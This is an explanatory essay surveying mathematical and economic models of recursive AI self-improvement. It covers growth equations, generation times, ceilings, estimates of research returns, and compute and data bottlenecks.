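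d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

So *r* is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last. If β is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

Papers that measure the returns to AI research often report the ratio λ/β and call that *r* as well. In the first example the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2, but both pass 1 at the same point. Published estimates of the ratio fall both above and below 1.

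Because *A* is efficiency here, the model describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent. But this bound depends on the assumption that AI can already do research as well as people.

### Faster than exponential growth without a singularity

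In the growth equation, any faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. If we replace *kA*ʳ with *A* ln *A* and measure time in years, the logarithm of *A* doubles every 0.69 years, so *A* squares itself in that time. Starting from 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10¹⁶. *A* eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date.

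There is a simple test for a singularity. If *A* rises at speed *f*(*A*), it takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*) to make the small gain d*A*. Adding up these times over the whole climb to infinity gives

*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*)

If the total time is finite, there is a singularity at *t*\*. For *A* ln *A* the total is infinite, so growth can continue forever. For *A* (ln *A*)², starting from *A* = 10, it is about 0.43 years, or just over five months. A small change in the formula can therefore determine whether growth becomes infinite in a finite time.

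Ord suggests that *A* ln *A* might arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others make discoveries, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, also preferred this formula, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that it is a narrow case, since growth falls below this rate if ideas get even slightly harder to find. But this kind of growth becomes much more common once a model allows for the time it takes to build each system.

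### Generation time

Developers have to design, train and deploy an AI system before it can help with the next one, so capability rises in steps. The *generation time* is the time from one system starting work to its successor starting work. If the generation time stays the same, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of generations can pass before any date and each adds a finite amount of capability.

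For example, if capability *A* starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of *A*² per year, it becomes infinite after one year. Now suppose instead that each system works for a year and then hands over to a successor whose capability is higher by *A*². Capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10 trillion. There is no singularity, but capability rises by 13 orders of magnitude in six years.

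Ord proves that a process of this kind has a singularity only if it meets two conditions:

- *The Zeno condition.* The generation times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
- *The boundlessness condition.* The gains add up to infinity, so capability passes every level.

Doing extremely well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In the table, *n* is the number of the generation.

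| Generation time in years | Gain in each generation | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | *A*² | No, the generations never get shorter |
| 1/*n* | Multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A* | No, the times add up to infinity |
| 1/*n*^1.01 | Adds 1/*n* | Yes |
| Halves each time | Half the previous gain | No, the gains add up to a finite total |

The third process looks the least impressive and would take about 100 years to reach its singularity. By year 50 it would have gone through about 4 × 10²⁹ generations, *A* would have risen by only about 69, and each new generation would take less time than light takes to cross an atom. This helps show why Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If generation times have a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot have a singularity.

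Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on how much each generation improves. In the example that adds *A*² each year, the doubling time falls from a year to 17 days by the sixth generation, but each generation still takes a year. Similarly, if capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but it would never reach a singularity if the pattern continued.

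Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. The reports would help show how much faster progress could get, but they could not prove that a singularity was coming, because both conditions for one depend on every future generation, which no finite record covers.

### Solomonoff's model

An early model of the feedback between AI and its own hardware comes from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. It follows two quantities, both starting at 1. One is the size of the computer science community, *c*, which includes AI systems as well as people. The other is *x*, the computing power that a dollar buys. The equations are

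d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *ac*

The first means that spending money at a rate *R* adds AI researchers, and that it adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second means that a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set *a* at 0.173, so that the original human community would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together the equations give

d*c*/d*t* = *a*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

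Once *c* is large, this is almost the growth equation with *r* = 2, so it has a singularity. Solomonoff assumed that AI systems equal to the whole community would initially cost $100 million and that people would spend $10 million a year on them. He calculated that the community would become infinite after about 11 years. Ten times the spending would shorten this to 4.6 years and a tenth would lengthen it to 21.5 years, so the date isn't very sensitive to spending.

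He didn't expect the infinity to happen. Costs had fallen only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and he thought the equations would break down when this stopped. But he considered a hundredfold increase in those 11 years very likely.

#### Adding a floor and a ceiling

Ord gives a simpler version. Computing speed doubles in two years, which doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The times add up to four years. This assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research, whereas the doublings described by Moore's law have needed more and more.

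Now suppose that each generation takes at least a sixteenth of a year, or about 23 days, and that there is a ceiling 13 orders of magnitude above the start, which is roughly Forethought's estimate of how much software could improve.

| Generation | Time it takes | Years since the start | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 | 8 |
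| 4 | 3 months | 3.75 | 16 |
| 5 | 46 days | 3.88 | 32 |
| 6 | 23 days | 3.94 | 64 |
| 14 | 23 days | 4.44 | 16,384 |
| 30 | 23 days | 5.44 | 1.1 billion |
| 43 | 23 days | 6.25 | 8.8 trillion |

Thirteen orders of magnitude are about 43.2 doublings, so growth ends after about 6.3 years. Most of this growth happens after the generations stop getting shorter. From then on, growth is an ordinary exponential, but it still multiplies capability by about 65,000 a year.

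The next table shows how long the climb takes with other floors and ceilings.

| Shortest generation | Ceiling at 5 orders of magnitude | 13 orders | 26 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 23 days | 4.6 years | 6.3 years | 9 years |
| 3 months | 6.9 years | 13.5 years | 24 years |
| 1 year | 18 years | 44 years | 87 years |

With a minimum of 23 days, raising the ceiling from 13 to 26 orders of magnitude adds less than three years. Keeping the ceiling at 13 orders and raising the minimum to a year adds almost 38 years. In this model, the date depends less on how far software can improve, which is very uncertain, than on the time needed to train and test a system.

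### Ord's ceilings and phases

The model above has a single ceiling, which it reaches at full speed. Ord thinks there are several kinds of ceiling. The first two columns of the table give his list, and the third lists what might raise each one.

| Ceiling | Reason for it | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, loses unfair games and cannot predict chaotic systems | Nothing |
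| Intelligence for given resources | The solar system has only one star | Slow expansion to other stars |
| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below the physical limits | Another technology |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may be far below the best possible program | Another kind of program |
| Training data | People never write down much of what they know | New observations and experiments |
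| The starting system | The first AI may have faults that its successors inherit | Starting again from another system |

Only the first is a ceiling for every possible mind. An intelligence explosion that stopped at one of the others might start again when somebody found a new material or a different kind of program.

To include a ceiling in an equation, Ord subtracts a term that is tiny at first and grows faster than the rest. One choice is

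d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*) − *f*(*A*)²/*K*

Growth stops when *f*(*A*) equals *K*. For example, if *f*(*A*) is *A*² and *K* is a million, *A* at first grows as if heading for a singularity but stops at 1,000. The subtracted term could represent a system running out of room for improvement as it nears perfection. It could also represent the strain of managing a larger and more complicated system, in which case growth might stop well below the best possible design.

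Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first, people do all the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Finally, capability nears a ceiling and growth levels off. In the worked example, generations shorten for almost four years, and the fast exponential lasts for a little over two.

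These phases assume that each generation multiplies capability by the same amount. If each adds the same amount instead, capability rises in a straight line once the generations stop getting shorter. Even a modest change could be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade's progress every year.

### How the choice of scale changes the curve

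A claim that capability grows exponentially needs a scale for measuring capability. Thorstad says that a singularity hypothesis has to begin by specifying the quantity that grows. The choice of quantity greatly affects Felten's main argument against an intelligence explosion, which uses the record of computer chess.

In his second post for Princeton CITP, Felten showed that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew exponentially. He asked what would happen if designing machines followed the same pattern. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its logarithm, and after a time *T* it would be roughly *T* log *T*. As *T* went from 100 to 1,000, intelligence would grow only about fifteenfold. Felten, who had studied computational complexity theory, found such diminishing returns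 very plausible, though he said that nobody can be certain.

In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten reports readers' objection that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Ord makes the same point. The model behind Elo gives each player a strength, and a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of beating them. Elo is the logarithm of that strength. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 33% a year.

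Felten defended Elo and argued that progress must level off near perfect play on either scale. That is true of chess, but it doesn't show that designing machines has a nearby limit too. The chess record also involves no feedback, because chess programs don't design chess programs. Felten's argument answers Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow well, since it describes a way it might not, but it isn't evidence that AI research works that way.

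*A* becomes infinite on a certain date if and only if its logarithm does. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. Switching between similar measures may change whether growth is exponential, but not whether there is a singularity. On Felten's assumption, there is no singularity whether we use *A* or its logarithm.

Other pairs of measures don't agree even about that. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* turns to systems that people grade by their error rate. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 5% of the hours it works, and the rate falls by one percentage point a year:

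| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per hour | 5% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Average hours between errors | 20 | 25 | 33 | 50 | 100 | Infinite |

The error rate falls in a straight line, while the time between errors follows the growth equation with an *r* of 2 and reaches a singularity in year 5. This singularity means only that the system has become perfectly reliable at one kind of task. It may still be unable to do harder ones.

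Ord says that METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between errors, so it could in principle become infinite without the system becoming as intelligent as a person. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the same progress looks like a gently rising straight line, according to *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026). The post adds that if time horizons measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress in AI before it. Few people would accept that, which is a good reason not to treat the time-horizon curve as a measure of intelligence.

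The most useful evidence about self-improvement is how long each system takes to help build the next and how much faster the next one works. People can measure both in months without agreeing on a unit of intelligence.

### A simulated search for better algorithms

The equations so far produce smooth curves or regular steps. A self-improving system that must search for better designs might progress much less evenly. The blogger niplav simulated such a search in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*.

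The model is a grid in which each point stands for an algorithm and has a value for how good that algorithm is at searching. A program originally written to draw mountain landscapes sets the values, so neighbouring points tend to be similar. The system starts at a random point and repeats three actions:

1. Its resources grow by 0.1%.
2. It looks at the neighbouring points and moves to the best one if that is an improvement.
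3. It searches every point in a surrounding block and moves to the best one it finds. The more intelligent the system is, the larger the block.

niplav ran the model once on each of 14 landscapes, with between one and eight dimensions and up to 43 million points. Each run lasted 2,048 steps. In nine of them the system's intelligence jumped at least once after the first step. Four runs had one such jump, four had two and one had three. In one run a single jump made the system about 16 times more intelligent.

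The jumps result from how the system searches. Once it reaches the best point in its block, it finds no better algorithms, and its intelligence rises only with its resources. The block slowly grows and may eventually include a higher peak. The system then moves there, becomes much better at searching, and can search a still larger block. In another run, the algorithm's value rose from 11 to 79, 173 and 246 in the first few steps, then stayed at 246 while resources kept growing.

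This is a local maximum like the one in the invented example of three systems, except that steady growth in computing power ends the plateau without anyone changing the approach. In that example, the builders had to choose a worse design for a while to get past it.

The simulation shows that such a pattern is possible, but not how likely it is in real AI. Its landscapes are much too easy to search, because most points are fairly good algorithms, while most real programs are useless. niplav also thinks that a branching tree would represent the space of programs better than a grid. Each landscape was run only once, so chance could explain any difference between them. In a later comment, niplav said they no longer really endorsed the post and wanted to redo it with many more runs.

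### Two economic models of sustained acceleration

Two papers from autumn 2026 examine when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more computing power or human researchers. Both build on Jones's equation but combine the effects of better AI differently.

#### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw the process as a network of causes. Each link has an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. In their main loop, more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds further improvements to algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. There is also a direct effect, because existing improvements can make new ones easier or harder to find. Progress accelerates if

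direct effect + (efficiency to capability × capability to new improvements) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, 1% more efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable finds improvements 1% faster. The total is then 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and progress accelerates. This total plays the same role as *r* in the growth equation, but it can change as AI improves.

Progress can come in "growth spurts", accelerating for a while and then slowing. Suppose that training an AI involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they make that one a thousand times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls by just under half. Some methods also have low ceilings. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

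Acceleration might also affect only some abilities. AI could improve faster at optimising algorithms, where it can check results quickly, than at other valuable work. An acceleration in AI research would then produce explosive progress on some tests and a plateau on others. But more capable AI could also earn money to buy chips and data, which would strengthen the feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. They put the average gain since early 2025 at about 9% a point, based on a fourfold rise in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported and the researchers consider too high. Recent gains could be above that average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points in that period and doubled again over the last four, the latest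 gain would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing.

#### Requiring both efficiency and capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, starts by objecting that Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity. This implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do some of them, and people have to do the rest.

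In this model better AI has two separate effects. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. When technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. A further number, σ, between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Acceleration requires both

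λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

If AI becomes more efficient but can't do a larger share of the tasks, the tasks left to humans become a bottleneck. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks instantly and σ is 0, so no task can make up for another. People can then concentrate on the remaining 10%, which makes research at most ten times faster. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, the maximum speedup is about 370 times.

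If AI improves only in capability, it takes over more tasks, but the same computing power has to cover all of them. Total research labour can't exceed what people and the fixed number of AI researchers supply together. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for the efficiency condition and 3.45 for the capability condition. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, but he says this isn't the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent acceleration even if both conditions held. It could also be too pessimistic, because it never allows AI to do all the research and treats an AI that surpasses the best people at a task as merely a more efficient one.

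#### Where the two models differ

In Cunningham and colleagues' main loop, a strong link can make up for a weak one. Elasticities of 0.5 and 3 multiply to 1.5, which is enough for acceleration even without a direct effect. In Tadepalli's model, a value of 3 for one condition doesn't help if the other is 0.8, because the lower value determines the long-run outcome. The models disagree less than these examples suggest, because Cunningham and colleagues also expect links to weaken when labour, data or computing power runs short. Tadepalli's model in effect describes in detail how one link would weaken.

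Tadepalli's two conditions also produce a singularity in his model, because the model has no generation time. Adding a minimum generation time would remove the singularity, by Ord's theorem, but could leave a long period of acceleration.

Neither condition includes a ceiling, but Cunningham and colleagues describe one that could stop an acceleration in software. Past improvements to algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. As an extreme case, they consider a formula in which capability is the computing power used for training, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *T* and *A*, the quality of the algorithms. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and better algorithms add nothing after that. Doubling the computing power would raise the ceiling to 40,000. But they suggest that past improvements may have favored large runs because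 developers expected to have more computing power every year and looked for methods that work at large scale. If so, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could look for methods that suit it, and the ceiling might be much higher.

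## Estimates of diminishing returns and bottlenecks in AI research

Whether progress accelerates in these models depends on how quickly AI research gets harder as it advances. Economists estimate this rate from historical data by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

The result is the ratio that papers on AI call *r*, the number of times performance doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If software efficiency doubles every year and total research doubles every two years, *r* is 2. Once AI systems do the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

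### Falling research productivity in chip-making

The best-known example is computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling about every two years only because the industry hired enough researchers to offset the fall in each one's productivity. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on an earlier version of the paper, puts that fall at about 6.8% a year, which halves productivity every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline everywhere they looked.

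Thorstad cites records like this one as a reason to expect slow progress in AI, but *r* for chips was high. The number of researchers doubled about every ten years while density doubled about five times per decade, so *r* was about 5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives 5 to 7 for the cost of computing, though they think this may be too high. Research productivity can therefore fall by a factor of 18 while *r* stays far above 1. Progress in chips didn't accelerate, because people did the research and better chips don't produce more people.

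The chip record is evidence about the speed of progress, but it can't show where a ceiling might be, because density rose about a millionfold in four decades without reaching one. It also covers only an 18-fold increase in researchers. Eth and Davidson expect full automation to provide the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, and nobody knows whether returns would stay as high over so large an increase.

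### Eth and Davidson's estimate for AI software

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. The best data they found are for image recognition, where the computing power needed to train a program to a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and got a central estimate of 1.4 for *r*, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

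The table adds estimates for other kinds of software. The estimate for language models is more recent and comes from a list that Tadepalli compiled.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

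The last figure, 4, is the roughest. It comes from dividing 28%, the yearly efficiency gain of the typical algorithm for large problems, by about 7%, the yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Many of those programmers and graduates never worked on algorithms.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for what such figures leave out. Developers also improve models after their main training, for example by giving them better tools, and find ways to run them faster. Eth and Davidson think this could raise *r* by a factor of up to 2. New abilities, which are mostly not captured by measures of efficiency, could plausibly double it again. They settle on a range of 1 to 4 for *r*. But in the past, researchers' computing power for experiments grew every year, which wouldn't happen if the supply of chips were fixed, so they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

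They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely", but say that nobody can be confident either way. Their final range gives this conclusion only modest support, because it runs from half the threshold for acceleration to twice the threshold. Both upward adjustments are also judgements rather than measurements. If we take the 1.4 for image recognition and apply only the reduction for fixed hardware, we get 0.7, and progress slows.

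Progress could still be fast while it is slowing. Suppose software takes a month to double in efficiency when automation begins. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months. With an *r* of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and in the model infinitely many doublings take less than three months in total.

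Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall towards zero as software approaches the best that a fixed supply of chips can run. A current estimate of *r* can therefore indicate how fast software might improve at first, but not where the improvement would stop. In ten years of data on image recognition, efficiency doubled about 13 times. Forethought's estimate of 12 orders of magnitude of software improvement equals about 40 doublings, so assuming a constant *r* throughout means extrapolating to about three times as many doublings as the data cover.

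### What counts as research effort

Most of these estimates measure research effort by the number of researchers. If a growing field attracts less able people, effort grows more slowly than the headcount, and the true *r* is higher than the estimate. If each researcher gets more computing power, effort grows faster than the headcount, and the true *r* is lower.

The error can easily reverse the conclusion. Suppose efficiency doubles every 12 months and the number of researchers every 18 months, which gives an *r* of 1.5. If computing also grows, so that total research input, counting both researchers and computing, doubles every nine months, *r* is only 0.75.

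Cunningham and colleagues therefore count people and computing together. Each year, staff at leading AI companies and computing for experiments both roughly tripled, while algorithms became about three times as efficient. That puts *r* at almost exactly 1. They left out the work that AI systems do, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this work now adds much to research effort, effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the same progress implies a lower *r*.

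Estimates of how fast efficiency grows differ even more. Tadepalli lists four measures. The last column of the table shows each measure's growth rate divided by the rate he uses for research staff, whose numbers grow about 2.4-fold a year.

| Measure of efficiency | Improvement per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
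| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Computing needed to train an image recogniser to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| The same for language models, counting only improvements that help equally at every size | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |

The low figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old designs with and without particular improvements. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help large training runs more than small ones. Those gains depended on training runs getting bigger, and that growth would stop if the supply of chips were fixed. As a forecast, 0.1 is probably too low, since researchers could adapt their methods to a fixed supply.

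Tadepalli combines the four measures into a central estimate of 1.07. In his simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning all five of his other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

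His estimate for capability, 3.45, looks much safer but extrapolates further beyond the data. He combines the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test, and assumes that the pattern of lengths continues indefinitely. On his figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do, so after ten doublings people would do only about 0.01% of the original work. Whether this is right depends on the rarest and longest research tasks, and a sample of 96 provides very little evidence about them.

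### Replacing computing power with thought

Research on AI software needs computing power to run experiments and people or AI systems to plan them. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to computing, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use about 20% more computing per researcher, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 will use about 5% more. Economists write it as σ, the symbol Tadepalli uses for substitution between tasks.

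Suppose a laboratory has one unit of research labour, *L*, and one of computing, *K*, and both matter equally. A standard formula for the amount of research it produces, when σ isn't 1, is

(½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows what happens if labour grows and computing stays at one unit.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
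| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of both, so adding researchers alone doesn't increase output. At 0.5, extra researchers can use the computers more carefully, but even an infinite number of them can only double output. At 1 or above, adding researchers can increase output without limit.

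Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for acceleration. If σ is above 1, the earlier condition still applies, and λ, which allows for duplicated work, must exceed β, which allows for ideas getting harder to find. If σ is exactly 1, λ is first multiplied by labour's share of research. With a λ of 0.6, a β of 0.4 and a labour share of one half, the product is 0.3, which is less than β, so progress slows. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

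A low elasticity caps the amount of research done each year, but software keeps improving, more and more slowly, for as long as better software is possible.

### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. Over this period, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which means that research labor and computing can easily replace each other.

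Their other calculation counts large experiments instead of raw computing power. As leading models grow, testing an idea at close to their size takes more computing power. Models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power got cheaper. This calculation gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

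Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments that each company can run, which strongly influences the second estimate. They warn that it could make that estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and that experiments took most of the rest. Using the wrong fraction would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

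The first result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold. When they used only data from 2020 onward, they got 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.7.

Both estimates also rely on records in which computing per researcher rose enormously. In a software explosion, AI systems would multiply the research workforce while the supply of chips stayed fixed, so computing per researcher would fall sharply. Companies replaced thought with computing when computing was cheap, but that is weak evidence that they could replace computing with thought.

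#### Whether experiments have to be large

The two calculations rest on different assumptions about whether researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the newest ones. Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think that small experiments may be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. A large workforce of AI researchers could remove mistakes from experiments before running them, and stop each one as soon as the answer was clear. More efficient software also reduces the computing that experiments need, and a researcher might one day train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop.

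The laptop would help only if researchers could still learn about new models from tests on old ones. If tests have to match the newest models, better software doesn't increase their number, because it makes the newest models more demanding by the same factor. Whitfill and Wu also show that learning from experiments a thousandth of the full size multiplies the number of useful experiments by 1,000, but only once. This doesn't change the condition for acceleration. Changing it would require researchers to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests.

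Cunningham and colleagues report one direct test of adding AI labour, in which METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending in a run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one small model, so it is weak evidence about research at a large company. Better agents might also make further progress before their returns fall off.

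### Data for AI research

AI systems also need data to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that a data shortage may delay the automation of AI research, but argues that once the research is automated, a shortage would only slow an intelligence explosion.

The amount of data matters least in this argument, because better software achieves the same ability with less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Data quality is a greater difficulty. Companies now improve it by filtering data from the internet and paying experts to demonstrate their work. To surpass the experts, AI systems will have to create better examples than any that exist, for instance by spending a long time on each problem and training their successors on the results.

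AI systems might also be worse at using their own inventions than at using human ones, because current systems need many examples to learn anything well. They understand the transformer, the design behind most language models, largely because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it. When an AI system invents something equally important, its successors will have only a few AI-written papers to learn from. AI systems could write the missing explanations themselves, but that would take time and computing power.

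Forethought argues that these difficulties are about as large at every stage, so they lengthen each step but progress still accelerates. For example, if steps that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The essay's author would be surprised if a lack of data made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion assumes that the handicap stays constant, and there is no evidence for that above the human level. How much the handicap could grow without stopping the acceleration depends on *r*. If each step takes half as long as the last, the handicap would have to double at every step to stop the acceleration. With Tadepalli's value of 1.07 for *r*, each doubling of efficiency takes only about 4% less time than the one before, so a handicap that grew by 5% with each doubling would stop it.

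Past estimates of *r* may also depend more on training data than they seem to. Forethought thinks that better data may account for much of the measured progress in algorithms. If companies made that progress by collecting what human experts already knew, AI systems that have surpassed those experts can't make further progress in the same way.

The claim in the essay's title is also narrower than it sounds. Its author thinks algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training runs stopped growing, which would halve *r* and "could very plausibly block" a software explosion. Forethought counts this as a shortage of computing power rather than data. Halving the estimate of 1.9 for language models gives 0.95, just below the threshold.

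### Skills outside the laboratory

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, doubts that automated AI research would quickly lead to superhuman ability in other work. He argues that a system gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies have nothing for it to practise on in most jobs. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In his view, a system confined to a data centre would keep improving at tests without getting much better at the work the tests are meant to measure.

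Reed argues that programming is an exception because the code programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice, not examples of the work, so learning more from each example doesn't help. Reed compares training on this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

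Reed also doesn't think that simulations can fill the gap. An AI system would have trouble checking a simulation of work it doesn't yet understand. Automatic graders are unreliable even in programming. In one test of how well AI systems fix real software, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the graders accepted. Some information also doesn't exist until somebody acts. Customers show what they want by how they respond to a product, so no simulation can contain their response in advance.

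Forethought replies that a trained system differs from a method of learning. A system trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced systems that mastered both games. The transformer was designed for text but also works for sound and images. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, and people now use it to study string theory. AI researchers could develop an efficient learning method on digital tasks and then apply it to ordinary jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would provide over 300 years of experience for training.

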